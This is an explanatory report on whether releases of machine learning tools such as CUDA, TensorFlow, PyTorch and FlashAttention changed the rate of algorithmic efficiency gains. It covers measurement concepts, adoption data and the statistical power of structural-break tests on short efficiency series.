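# Trend Breaks in Algorithmic Progress Around Machine Learning Tooling Releases

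## What algorithmic efficiency is and what a trend break would look like

Training a machine learning model takes a large amount of arithmetic, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Over the years, researchers have found better model designs and training procedures that let a model reach a given level of performance with fewer operations. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training computation, or "compute", a fixed level of performance requires. OpenAI similarly defines it as a reduction in the compute needed to train a specific capability.

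The field's tools have changed over the same years. Programmers build models with frameworks such as PyTorch, which supply ready-made parts for neural networks, and run them through compilers and libraries of fast routines on specialised chips. A tooling release is the public release of any such framework, library, compiler or chip. Whether efficiency began to improve faster after the major releases matters to a current debate about AI systems that help with AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some observers see these systems as the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, while others compare them to earlier aids such as modern programming languages and spreadsheets. If efficiency did improve faster after those releases, that would be evidence that better research tools speed up research as a whole.

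### Measuring progress at a fixed level of performance

For a classic problem such as sorting a list, computer scientists can work out how the number of steps grows with the length of the list. This kind of analysis rarely works for neural networks, because they give approximate answers to problems that have no clear size. Research papers usually report higher scores but not how much computation it took to reach them. Scores are also hard to compare, because a rise in accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is much harder to achieve than a rise from 89% to 94%, although both are about five points.

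Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by holding performance constant. They took the accuracy of a well-known earlier model as the target and counted the operations that later models needed to reach it. Their count is the product of the operations per training image, the number of images in one pass through the data, and the number of passes. A new design can therefore improve efficiency by using fewer operations per pass or by learning in fewer passes.

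Suppose that a task needs 100 units of compute in one year and 25 units two years later. Efficiency has risen by a factor of four, which is two doublings in 24 months, so the doubling time is 12 months. For less convenient numbers the formula is

doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 / ln (old compute / new compute).

Had the later model needed 40 units, the gain would have been 2.5 and the doubling time about 18 months.

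Effective compute is the physical compute used in a training run multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. In the example, 100 units in the later year are worth 400 units of the earlier year's compute. A laboratory that had also tripled its physical compute to 300 units would have 1,200 units of effective compute, a twelvefold increase (3 × 4) over the original 100. An observer who knows only this combined increase needs a good figure for physical compute to work out the algorithmic share correctly. OpenAI likens the adjustment to correcting money for inflation, except that each unit of compute achieves more as time passes. Hernandez and Brown tie the idea to a thought experiment about how much someone would have had to scale up the old models, with more parameters, more data and a little tuning, to match the new ones.

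A related quantity puts a value on one innovation at a time. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which compute would have to rise to match the innovation's benefit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use it for techniques that developers apply after the main training run, and they calculate it in four steps:

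1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the higher performance of a model trained with the same C, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the plain model would need five times the compute, the gain is 5.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) extends the definition from a single number to a function of compute. If a new algorithm needs only C/f(C) compute to match the old algorithm's result at compute C, its gain at that scale is f(C). In the simple case, f is constant, so an algorithm with a gain of 4 needs a quarter of the compute at every scale. For a scale-dependent innovation, f changes with C, so the gain has to be stated for a specific amount of compute.

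### Why efficiency goes on a log scale

If efficiency doubles every year, it runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64. The growth rate is constant, but on a linear axis the curve stays nearly flat and then rises steeply, which is easy to mistake for an acceleration. The last year's rise, 32 points, is larger than all the earlier rises combined.

On a logarithmic axis, every doubling has the same height, so exponential progress at a constant rate appears as a straight line. The slope, in doublings per year, is one divided by the doubling time in years. If progress accelerates, the doubling time shortens and the line gets steeper.

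Researchers also build the straight line into their estimates of the rate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, describes two approaches. In the first, researchers pick a level of capability, find models that reach it with less and less compute, and take the slope of the line through them. In the second, they fit a statistical model that links compute, capability and time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the second approach. Its main equation treats algorithmic progress as if it multiplied a model's size and its training data by factors that grow at constant exponential rates. A fit of this form gives the average pace over the period, and it cannot show a change of pace unless the analyst adds a term for one.

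### Level shifts and trend breaks

A series can depart from its old trend through a level shift or a trend break, which look alike at first. For algorithmic efficiency, a level shift is a one-off jump after which the old slope resumes, while a trend break is a lasting change in the slope. Economists have long distinguished the two. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, modelled the crash of 1929 as a sudden change in the level of economic series, and the slowdown after the 1973 oil shock as a change in the slope of American output.

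The invented figures below show efficiency as a multiple of its year 0 value. A new tool comes out just after the year 2 measurement.

| Year | No effect | Level shift | Trend break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 64 | 256 |
| 6 | 64 | 128 | 1,024 |

With the level shift, the tool brings one extra doubling, and efficiency then doubles once a year as before. On a log plot, the line steps up and then continues at its old slope. With the trend break, the doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, so efficiency quadruples every year and the gap to the "no effect" column keeps widening. A task that took 1,024 units of compute in year 0 takes 16 units in year 6 if the tool had no effect, 8 after the level shift and 1 after the trend break.

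In year 3, however, the two columns agree exactly. One observation after the release cannot tell a jump from a new slope.

An equation can hold both possibilities at once. The following is a slight variant of the one that Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, recommend for judging, say, a smoking ban:

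log₂ E = a + b·t + s·X + k·X·(t − t₀)

E is efficiency, t is time in years, and t₀ is the release date. X is 0 up to the release and 1 after it. b is the slope before the release, s is the jump at the release, and k is the change in slope. In the table, b is always 1. The level shift has s = 1 and k = 0, and the trend break has s = 0 and k = 1.

Real effects can also take the more complicated shapes that Lopez Bernal and colleagues include, such as a slope change that begins after a lag, or a temporary slope change that leaves only a higher level. The temporary change is plausible for tools, because efficiency might grow faster while adoption spreads and return to its old pace once nearly everyone has switched. If the data ended partway through adoption, the faster growth would look like a trend break. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise analysts to decide on the expected shape beforehand,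 based on what they know of the mechanism, because choosing the shape that fits best makes it more likely that they will mistake chance fluctuations for an effect.

### How a tool could raise the pace

The mechanism also matters because a tool's effect on a FLOP count depends heavily on what the tool does. A new tool might run the same arithmetic faster, let researchers try more ideas, or make larger training runs possible.

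Chips rarely run at their peak arithmetic speed, and the share of that peak that a training run achieves is called its hardware utilisation. Much of the lost time is spent moving data in and out of memory. Software that reduces this time finishes the run sooner, but the run still performs the same number of operations, so efficiency measured in FLOP does not improve.

A faster algorithm can even look less efficient when efficiency is measured by the number of operations (FLOPs). *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) rewrote attention, the step in which a language model relates each piece of a text to the others, so that it accessed the chip's slower memory far less often. In a test on a medium-sized version of the language model GPT-2, memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and the attention step ran nearly six times as fast, taking 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. The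 operation count rose about 13%, from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, because the method recalculates some values that the standard version stores.

Hernandez and Brown say they exclude gains from higher chip utilisation, better low-level routines and lower-precision arithmetic. It is less obvious whether Ho and colleagues count such gains. They list software frameworks and FlashAttention among the algorithmic improvements in their field, but they approximate compute from parameter count and training data size, and a faster routine changes neither.

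The evidence on how much this omission matters is mixed. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which one entrant gained a 30% speedup essentially by switching to a newly released PyTorch component. However, the essay *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* concludes that savings in FLOP track savings in time well and that software gains look relatively minor in comparison.

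Software improvements also can't always be separated cleanly from algorithmic ones. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) excluded later re-implementations of old models from their data, partly because newer libraries and compilers might have improved them unnoticed.

Better tools can let researchers try more ideas. A framework that cuts a week of programming to an afternoon doesn't change the FLOP count when it is released, but it can help researchers find a better algorithm sooner, and that algorithm then lowers the count. The tool therefore affects the series indirectly, after a delay, and only to the extent that the extra experiments succeed. This effect bears most closely on whether tools speed up research, and it is also the most likely source of a true trend break. If researchers found improvements twice as often, and each was as large as before,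 the slope of log efficiency would double.

That second condition may well fail. Hernandez and Brown cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found across many fields that ideas become harder to find, so steady growth takes ever more research effort. A good tool might then only offset this growing difficulty. The trend line would stay straight when it would otherwise have flattened, so the tool would have helped without producing a trend break.

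Software that divides one training run among thousands of chips allows larger runs than were possible before, which use more physical compute. A task that needed 25 units of compute still needs 25, so a correct efficiency series does not change. Larger runs can affect the series only if the analyst mistakes gains from compute for gains from algorithms, or the reverse.

Steady utilisation can hide inventive work. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that keeping utilisation steady takes a lot of effort as chips get faster and engineers spread runs across more of them. An outsider sees a bigger model and the same utilisation as last year, and attributes all the progress to compute.

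A new tool can also create the appearance of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a lenient performance target and 29 times as efficient at a stricter one, which takes more compute to reach. If a tool moves the field from the smaller runs to the larger ones, the measured gain from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer more than triples without any new algorithm.

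## The tooling releases and the trace each could leave in the data

An analyst needs to know when a tool arrived before looking for its effect, and many tools have more than one plausible date. NVIDIA announced CUDA, which lets programmers run general calculations on the company's graphics processors (GPUs), on 8 November 2006 (NVIDIA, 2006). It released a public beta on 16 February 2007 (NVIDIA, 2007), and its release notes list June 2007 for version 1.0.

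The academic tools are harder to date. Work on Theano, a Python library that turns mathematical expressions into fast code, began in 2008 according to *Theano* (Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues, 2016), but the paper introducing it appeared in 2010. *Caffe* (Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2014) mentions the "first six months since public release" of the Caffe framework, which puts the release around the end of 2013. It also dates cuda-convnet, an earlier package for training image-recognition networks on GPUs, to 2012.

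The table below gives the first public release where there is a clear one.

| Tool | Date | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA | February 2007 (public beta) | General-purpose programming of NVIDIA's GPUs |
| Theano | 2010 (paper) | Automatic gradients and GPU code from Python |
| cuda-convnet | 2012 | Fast GPU training of image networks |
| Caffe | Around the end of 2013 | Ready-made image networks, with code and trained models |
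| cuDNN | October 2014 (paper) | A shared library of fast GPU routines for neural networks |
| TensorFlow | November 2015 | One system for devices from phones to large clusters |
| PyTorch | January 2017 | Models that run and debug like ordinary Python programs |
| Tensor-core GPUs | May 2017 (announcement) | Chip units for fast low-precision matrix arithmetic |
| Hugging Face Transformers | November 2018 (under an earlier name) | Pretrained language models behind a common interface |
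| Megatron-LM | September 2019 (paper) | Splitting one large language model across many GPUs |
| DeepSpeed | February 2020 | Memory savings that let a cluster train larger models |
| Triton | July 2021 (version 1.0) | Fast GPU routines written in a Python-like language |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 (paper) | Attention with far less memory traffic |
| torch.compile | March 2023 (in PyTorch 2.0) | Automatic compilation of PyTorch models into faster code |

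### Reported speedups

Developers measured their speedups against very different baselines. NVIDIA advertised CUDA as up to 100 times faster than traditional approaches, a figure for computing in general rather than machine learning. In the 2010 Theano paper, Bergstra, Breuleux and Bastien compared Theano with rival implementations of common machine learning algorithms and reported speedups of 1.6 to 7.5 times on ordinary processors and 6.5 to 44 times on GPUs.

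*TensorFlow* (Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015) reports that an image network called Inception trained six times as fast after it was moved to TensorFlow from DistBelief, Google's previous in-house system. Because the comparison was with Google's older software, it is weak evidence of how much a university group gained by switching from Theano or Caffe.

The cuDNN test is cleaner because Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *cuDNN*, trained the same model in Caffe on the same type of GPU with and without the new library. The library cut total time by about 26%, which they report as a 36% speedup. On the five benchmark layers they timed, it still reached only 23% to 35% of the GPU's peak speed.

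PyTorch had no comparable speed advantage. Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *PyTorch*, found it within 17% of the fastest framework on every benchmark they ran, and they attribute this to all the frameworks passing most of the computation to the same NVIDIA libraries. They were willing to give up 10% of speed for a much simpler tool. The slowdown can be larger than that. *Comparing the costs of abstraction for DL frameworks* (2021) compared four versions of one image network and found PyTorch almost ten times slower than the others in some evaluation runs, although the gap narrowed with larger images and batches. If PyTorch sped up research, it probably did so by saving researchers' time.

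### From release to adoption

Most outsiders couldn't use a tool before its release date, but insiders often had it sooner. Dozens of Google teams had switched to TensorFlow before the company released it in November 2015. TensorFlow's effect could therefore begin before that date in a series that contains mostly Google models.

Interest outside Google spread within weeks. *Engineering value* (Rock, 2022) reports that TensorFlow was among the most popular machine learning libraries by the end of 2015, judged by users' stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Barham and colleagues, 2016) described it as widely used in research by May 2016, and Google's *Celebrating TensorFlow’s First Year* (2016) counted more than 3,000 related GitHub repositories in November 2016. However, stars and repositories measure interest better than research use. Theano was also still active, with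 about 38,000 downloads in one month of spring 2016.

PyTorch's spread is easier to follow because there are counts of the papers that mention it. In The Gradient's *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019* (2019), Horace He searched conference papers for mentions of PyTorch or TensorFlow. He excluded papers that mentioned both and papers with authors from Google or Facebook, the companies behind the two frameworks. The shares below are calculated from his counts.

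| Conference | Field | PyTorch share, 2018 | PyTorch share, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | Computer vision | 41% (82 of 198) | 69% (280 of 405) |
| NAACL | Language | 26% (12 of 46) | 76% (66 of 87) |
| ACL | Language | 43% (26 of 60) | 76% (103 of 136) |
| ICLR | General machine learning | 31% (24 of 78) | 57% (70 of 123) |
| ICML | General machine learning | 37% (23 of 63) | 57% (69 of 122) |
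| All five | | 38% (167 of 445) | 67% (588 of 873) |

PyTorch overtook TensorFlow in research roughly two years after its release, measured by share of the papers that name one of the two frameworks. This measure doesn't show how much of all research used PyTorch. Individual organisations could take longer. OpenAI adopted PyTorch only in January 2020, according to KDnuggets' *OpenAI is Adopting PyTorch… They Aren’t Alone* (2020). Employers also lagged. In April 2019, TensorFlow appeared in three times as many job listings as PyTorch, according to Futurum Group's *With the Rise of PyTorch TensorFlow’s Deep Learning Dominance May Be Waning*.

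By 2017, most researchers who took up PyTorch could have used TensorFlow instead. The relevant effect is therefore PyTorch's advantage over TensorFlow, which may be much smaller than the advantage of either over writing GPU code by hand.

### What each type of tool should change

Faster GPU routines, or kernels, should reduce the time and cost of training soon after release but leave the FLOP count roughly unchanged. cuDNN, Triton, FlashAttention and torch.compile should all have this effect, as should tensor-core GPUs. Adoption can be quick because users often don't have to rewrite their models. Caffe users, for example, could turn on cuDNN with one setting at installation.

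cuDNN's 36% speedup is log₂ 1.36, or about 0.44 of a doubling. If training speed at fixed performance doubled every year, this speedup would produce a level shift worth about five months of progress. But an abrupt rise in FLOP efficiency just after a kernel release would be poor evidence that the kernel caused it.

Researchers may also use the time and memory they save to train larger models. Chetlur and colleagues say that cuDNN's lower memory use allowed the Chinese company Baidu to train larger models with larger batches, and the TensorFlow team used its sixfold speedup to train a new class of larger image models. A faster kernel can then show up in the data as more compute per training run, with little change in run time.

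Tools that make programming easier should instead change the slope of FLOP efficiency, after a lag. The main candidates are Theano, Caffe, PyTorch and the Hugging Face library. Jia and colleagues wrote that reproducing a published result could take months of work, so a framework with working reference models could free a lot of time for new experiments. Horace He makes a similar point about PyTorch, arguing that a 10% faster run doesn't matter to most researchers, who care more about how quickly they can try out an idea.

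The adoption figures give a sense of how gradual the change would be. Suppose that PyTorch users improved efficiency by 1.5 doublings a year while everyone else managed 1, and that the pace of the field were the average of the two, weighted by use. With the shares from the five conferences standing in for use, the slope would be

1 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 1.19 doublings a year in 2018, and

1 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 1.34 doublings a year in 2019.

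Even with a large assumed benefit, the pace would have risen by only a third about two and a half years after release. New experiments also take time to succeed and reach publication, which would delay the bend further. A model with a sharp bend at January 2017 would fit such a gradual change badly.

The average is also a poor guide to a frontier series, which includes only the models that were the best or most efficient when released. A few laboratories produce most of those models, so when one of them switched tools could affect the series more than the habits of many other groups.

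Frameworks may also restrict which ideas researchers can easily explore. For example, existing GPU versions of capsule networks, an unusual design, ran about 100 times slower than an optimal version would. A popular framework might therefore speed up work on standard designs while discouraging work on others.

A framework could change the FLOP count directly if its default settings help models learn in fewer passes. Its users would then get a one-off gain in efficiency without any new research. The 2021 comparison of PyTorch with lower-level code found that PyTorch set a network's starting weights by a method missing from its documentation. The version written directly in cuDNN learned much less well on the two harder datasets, but copying PyTorch's method did not fix this, and the cause remained unclear.

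Distributed training tools such as Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed should first raise the compute used in the largest runs. FLOP efficiency should stay flat, apart from any later apparent gain from scale-dependent innovations. According to Synced's *A Brief History of Deep Learning Frameworks*, BERT, GPT-3 and similar language models created demand for frameworks that could train across hundreds or thousands of devices.

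TensorFlow's influence is especially hard to test because its developers promised faster training, easier experiments and runs on hundreds of machines. A drop in training time, a delayed change in slope and a jump in compute would therefore all be consistent with an effect of TensorFlow.

### Releases as natural experiments

A more convincing test would compare researchers who gained access to a tool with similar researchers who did not. No published study appears to have done this for a framework release and measured the effect on research output or algorithmic efficiency, and the closest studies measure something else.

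Rock treats the launch of TensorFlow as a natural experiment, because few people expected Google to give the software away. He used more than 180 million job records from LinkedIn to compare firms with different exposure to AI skills before and after the launch. Among firms with assets that complement AI, each 1% increase in exposure was associated with a rise of about $11 million in market value. LinkedIn members also began adding AI skills to their profiles much faster, which supports the first step of the argument, that an easier tool lets more people do the work. But Rock found no matching rise in firms' productivity at the time, and he attributes the higher valuations to expectations about future returns.

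*Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) studies PyTorch's move from Meta to the non-profit Linux Foundation in September 2022, using data on 4,138 people who contributed code to PyTorch between April 2020 and September 2023. Participation by outside firms rose by about 25%, mainly because of chip manufacturers, while Meta's fell sharply, so the total number of contributors grew only slightly. Because PyTorch was already free to use before the move, the study isolates a change in who controlled the tool and can't show how its release affected research.

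The study also shows how hard it is to find a comparison group. Yue and Nagle considered contributors to TensorFlow, but the two projects were already on different trends before the move, so they used TensorFlow only in a more elaborate analysis that also compared different types of firm. A study of research output would probably have the same problem.

Other studies look at models or whole fields. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) finds that language-model researchers became more active on GitHub after Meta released its LLaMA model, but cautions against strong causal conclusions. *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) estimates that deep learning raised publications by 42% in computer vision and 35% in language processing. Deep learning is a research approach that many tools supported, so these estimates don't isolate the effect of any one tool. More papers also need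 not mean faster gains in efficiency.

PyTorch's share rose by 50 percentage points at NAACL between 2018 and 2019 but by only 26 at ICLR, so an analyst could check whether efficiency gains sped up more in language research. But language research was also changing for other reasons. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that the number of papers on BERT and related models at NeurIPS, another major conference, more than tripled from 2019 to 2021.

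### Too many candidate dates

The releases are also close together. From Caffe to torch.compile, the longest gap between neighbouring entries in the table is 18 months, between tensor-core GPUs in May 2017 and the Hugging Face library in November 2018. Every two-year window in that period therefore contains at least one release.

If Caffe's release counts as January 2014, the period runs for 110 months. If an analyst credits a tool with any break in the year after its release, 96 of those months qualify, so a break at a randomly chosen date would have a candidate tool about 87% of the time. A six-month limit would still cover 57 months, or about half, and a two-year limit, which PyTorch's adoption makes reasonable, would cover all 110.

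A longer list of releases would fill the remaining gaps. The *cuda-convnet* project page announced a faster successor in July 2014, and Synced's history also lists Chainer, CNTK and MXNet among the decade's frameworks. Algorithmic advances also came in these years. ResNet, an influential image network, appeared in 2015, the same year as TensorFlow, and the Transformer appeared in 2017, the same year as PyTorch and tensor-core GPUs.

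Choosing the tool, the series and the lag in advance would rule out many of these matches and reduce the risk of testing many dates. It still would not separate the effects of TensorFlow from those of PyTorch. Their releases were only 14 months apart, and PyTorch took about two years to become the majority choice, so any gradual effects would overlap.

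## Testing a short series for a break: statistical power and timing

If efficiency does not jump at the release, the equation for level shifts and trend breaks reduces to a broken-line regression, in which two straight lines meet at the possible break date t₀:

log₂ E = a + b·t + k·max(0, t − t₀) + error

As before, E is efficiency, b is the old slope and k is the change in slope. The error is a model's distance from the line, in doublings. These errors would make the estimate of k differ from zero even if nothing had changed at t₀, so an analyst needs to test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

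### Known dates, unknown dates and several breaks

If the analyst fixed t₀ in advance, the simplest test divides the estimate of k by its standard error, the typical size of the estimate's chance variation. With no break and independent errors, this ratio falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. The tests in *Simple, Robust and Powerful Tests of the Breaking Trend Hypothesis* also use the normal distribution when the break date is known, but they don't require the analyst to know how the errors are correlated.

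Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, asked the more general question of whether new observations belong to the same regression as earlier ones. The Chow test fits one line to the whole series and then a separate line to each part. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test compares the improvement with the error that remains:

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 4)]

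S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the separate lines, and n is the number of observations. The 2 and the 4 appear because each line has two coefficients, a level and a slope. In an example from *The Chow Test*, a page on the statistics program SHAZAM, two groups of 11 observations have an S₁ of 0.118 and an S₂ of 0.159. F is 13.9, which implies that S is about 0.71. If there were no break, F would exceed 3.55 only 5% of the time.

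Neither threshold is valid if the analyst chose t₀ after looking at the data. The usual distribution doesn't apply in that case because a series without a break has no break date to estimate. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked out the distribution of the largest statistic over all the dates the analyst tries, which is the statistic used in the sup-F (supremum F) test.

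When an analyst tests many possible break dates, the largest statistic tends to be high even without a break, so the threshold has to be higher than for a single known date. Andrews (2003), a corrigendum, gives 5% thresholds of 8.68 if one coefficient may change and 11.72 if two may. For a known date, the large-sample thresholds are 3.84 (1.96 squared) and 5.99. The higher thresholds apply when the analyst excludes break dates in the first and last 15% of the series. In an eight-year series, that excludes any release in the first or last 14 months.

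Testing for a break in a trend line requires its own threshold. Doornik (2022), in *Testing for Breaks in Trends with an Application to Fertility*, simulated this case and fitted a formula to the results. For a change in slope without a jump, the formula gives a threshold of about 5.9 in a long series and 6.7 with 100 observations. Standard tables are too strict for this test. In Doornik's simulations, using one of them led to false breaks only 1.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The likely reason is that two broken lines with bends a year apart look almost the same, so trying both dates adds little to the chance of finding a false break.

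A series could also bend more than once, since there are more than a dozen tooling releases to consider. Bai and Perron (1998) developed the theory for estimating several breaks and testing how many there are in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*. Their method chooses the break dates that leave the smallest total squared error. Casini and Perron (2018) explain in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* that an analyst can calculate the error for each possible segment once and then search for the best combination. A series of 24 models has at most 300 segments. Casini and Perron recommend testing first for any breaks, up to a limit such as five, and only then testing whether each extra break improves the fit enough.

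The method can misdate changes in a trend's slope. If a series has two breaks in its level and the analyst allows for only one, the estimate still settles on one of the true dates as the data grow. Doornik's simulations show that this can fail when the breaks are in the slope. For example, if an eight-year series steepens by the same amount one third and two thirds of the way through, the best-fitting single bend is at year 4, midway between the true breaks, even when the data contain no errors.

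### How often a test would detect a real change

Suppose a series contains 24 models, one every four months for eight years. Efficiency grows by 0.75 doublings a year, or one doubling every 16 months, and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of one doubling. A tool comes out at the end of year 4, and the slope changes immediately. The analyst knows the release date.

Each half of the series has its own slope, estimated from 12 dates. Within each half, the squared distances of the dates from their average add up to 15.9, so each slope has a standard error of 1/√15.9, or 0.25. The standard error of the difference between the two slopes is √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.355 doublings a year. This figure is the same whether or not the two lines have to meet, because the break is at the midpoint.

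A 50% acceleration would raise the slope by 0.375, to 1.125 doublings a year. That increase is 1.06 standard errors, and the estimate must reach 1.96 to pass the test. The test would therefore detect the acceleration only when sampling error adds at least 0.90, which happens about 18% of the time. If the rate doubled, the change would be 2.11 standard errors and the test would detect it about 56% of the time. These detection rates assume the scatter is known. If the analyst estimates it from the same 24 models, the rates fall to about 17% and 52%.

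For 80% power, the real change has to be 2.8 standard errors. With 24 models, that is about one extra doubling a year, a rise from 0.75 to about 1.75. Detecting the 50% acceleration with the same power would take about 170 models over the same eight years, and a doubled rate would take about 42.

For a break at the midpoint of an evenly spread series, the calculation reduces to

standard error of k ≈ 13.9·σ / (L·√n)

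where σ is the scatter in doublings, L is the length of the series in years and n is the number of models. Halving the scatter helps as much as quadrupling the number of models. The same is true of doubling the length, as long as the new slope lasts. With 24 models over 16 years, the test would detect the 50% acceleration about 56% of the time.

If the break date is unknown, the threshold of 5.9 requires the estimate to reach 2.44 standard errors instead of 1.96. At the true date, a 50% acceleration passes this threshold about 8% of the time and a doubled rate about 37%. The search can also detect the break at a neighbouring date, so the real power is somewhat higher, but it can't exceed the 18% and 56% of the known-date test. About 230 models would be enough for 80% power against the 50% acceleration. A series of 24 models would need a threshold higher than 5.9, so these figures are slightly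 optimistic.

Sources disagree on whether another test would do better than the sup-F test. The manual for the statistics package Stata describes tests that average over all the dates as much more powerful, and as the best choice for small changes. Casini and Perron prefer either the sup-F approach or a weighted average that gives most weight to the highest statistics. They cite work in which simple averages performed worse, and they doubt that theory based on very small changes is a good guide.

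A test can also detect a break without dating it well. In the 24-model example, if the rate doubled, the estimated date would have a margin of error of roughly two years either way. TensorFlow and PyTorch came out 14 months apart, so we could not tell which release coincided with the break. For the 50% acceleration, the margin would cover the whole series. Casini and Perron similarly report that, among more formal methods, those with the most accurate coverage can give an interval as long as the entire sample.

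### Adoption lags and other timing problems

The analysis so far assumes that the slope changes on the release date, but adoption is usually gradual, as it was with PyTorch. The software company Estima warns that a test for a sharp break may work less well when coefficients change gradually.

Suppose instead that the slope rises steadily from the end of year 4 to the end of year 6. For the 50% acceleration, the slope would be 0.75 at the start of this period, about 0.94 after one year and 1.125 at the end. The analyst still fits a sharp bend at the release date. With the 24 dates, the estimated change averages only 81% of the real change, or about 0.31 instead of 0.375. The test then detects the acceleration about 14% of the time, and reaching 80% power would take about 250 models instead of 170.

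The time from first experiments to publication adds another delay. If this pushes the ramp back a year, so that it runs from year 5 to year 7, the regression estimates the change at half its true size. A true doubling of the rate is then as hard to detect as a sudden 50% acceleration on the release date.

Google's teams had access to TensorFlow before its public release, and such early access can make a series bend before the release date. *Simple and Robust Tests of the Quadratic Break Trend Hypothesis* (Correia, 2016) describes a similar case from economics. Spain joined the European Community in 1986, and the economist Antonio Montañés expected a break in a Spanish economic series that year but found it a year earlier. According to Correia, Montañés showed that a small dating error does not reduce a test's power in a very large sample but does in a finite one.

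The table gives the chance of detecting a break with the same 24 models in each case. All the tests use the 5% level, and all except the sup-F test assume that the break date is known.

| What happens and how the analyst tests it | 50% acceleration | Doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp bend at year 4, test of the slope | 18% | 56% |
| Sharp bend at year 4, Chow test of level and slope | 14% | 46% |
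| Sharp bend at year 4, sup-F test | 8% to 18% | 37% to 56% |
| Sharp bend one year before or after the tested date | 15% | 43% |
| Sharp bend at year 2, tested at year 2 | 11% | 28% |
| Ramp from year 4 to year 6, tested at year 4 | 14% | 41% |
| Ramp from year 5 to year 7, tested at year 4 | 8% | 18% |

The year 2 figures are low because two years of data give a poor estimate of the slope before the break. This matters for Theano, Caffe and other early tools, which came out before or near the start of many machine learning series. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes the same limitation for one benchmark with only about a year of data before the suspected break.

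Early data can also be sparse, as Ho and colleagues report for language models before 2017. If only 6 of the 24 models came from the first four years, the standard error for a break at year 4 would rise from 0.355 to 0.37, or to 0.41 if the equation also allowed a jump. In this calculation, sparse early data raises the standard error less than a break close to the start does. A few unusual early models could still distort the result more than the calculation suggests, because the estimate of the old slope would depend on them.

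An acceleration that lasts only while researchers switch to a new tool is even harder to detect. Casini and Perron point out that a single-break test has difficulty with two breaks when the first and last parts of a series follow the same pattern. In the 24-model example, the slope test would detect a doubled rate that lasted only from year 4 to year 6 about 18% of the time. An analyst who did detect it would probably report it as a smaller, permanent change.

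### How false breaks arise

A test's 5% false-positive rate holds only if the errors are independent. Errors in an efficiency series are often correlated over time, because researchers build on each other's methods and one unusually efficient design can influence the next several models. A run of models above the trend line then looks like a change in slope.

Doornik simulated series of 100 observations with no break to measure how often correlated errors lead to false detections. When half of each error carried over to the next observation, an uncorrected search for a change in slope found a break 41% of the time instead of 5%. When nine-tenths carried over, it found one 91% of the time. A standard correction reduced these rates to 9% and 23%, and Doornik's own test reduced them to 6% and 3%.

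Correlated errors reduce a test's power to detect a break, and correcting for the correlation cannot restore it. In Doornik's simulations, a test at the 1% level found a slope change of 0.04 per observation 47% of the time when the errors were independent. When the errors accumulated instead of fading, the same test found a change of 0.5, more than twelve times as large, only 35% of the time.

Papers that report several models create a similar problem. Ho and colleagues initially had 14 models from one paper, so they limited each paper to three in their main analysis. In a separate check, they estimated a correlation of about 0.45 between the errors of models from the same paper. If the 24 models came from eight papers with three models each, that correlation would mean they held about as much information as 13 independent models. Treating all 24 as independent would make the standard error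 too small and lead an analyst to find a false break about 15% of the time.

A frontier series can show a break simply because more models come out. Suppose the average model improves at a constant rate, individual models vary around that average with a standard deviation of one doubling, and an analyst keeps the most efficient model of each year. The best of 3 models is on average 0.85 doublings above the average, and the best of 30 is 2.04 above. If the number of models released each year rose from 3 to 30 over two years, the frontier would gain an extra 1.2 doublings, or 0.6 a year. With a base rate of 0.75 doublings a year, that would look like an 80% acceleration, but it would end once the number of models stopped growing.

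This matters for frameworks because they make models easier to build. A framework that only helped more groups publish would still raise the frontier for a while. Anyone using the best available model would benefit, but this would not mean that methods were improving faster. Epoch AI notes that more frequent releases can also make progress look faster in a series that includes only records. As a check, it also fitted its curves to daily values taken from straight lines between successive records. It ran another version with the main numbered releases of three large developers, whether or not they set records.

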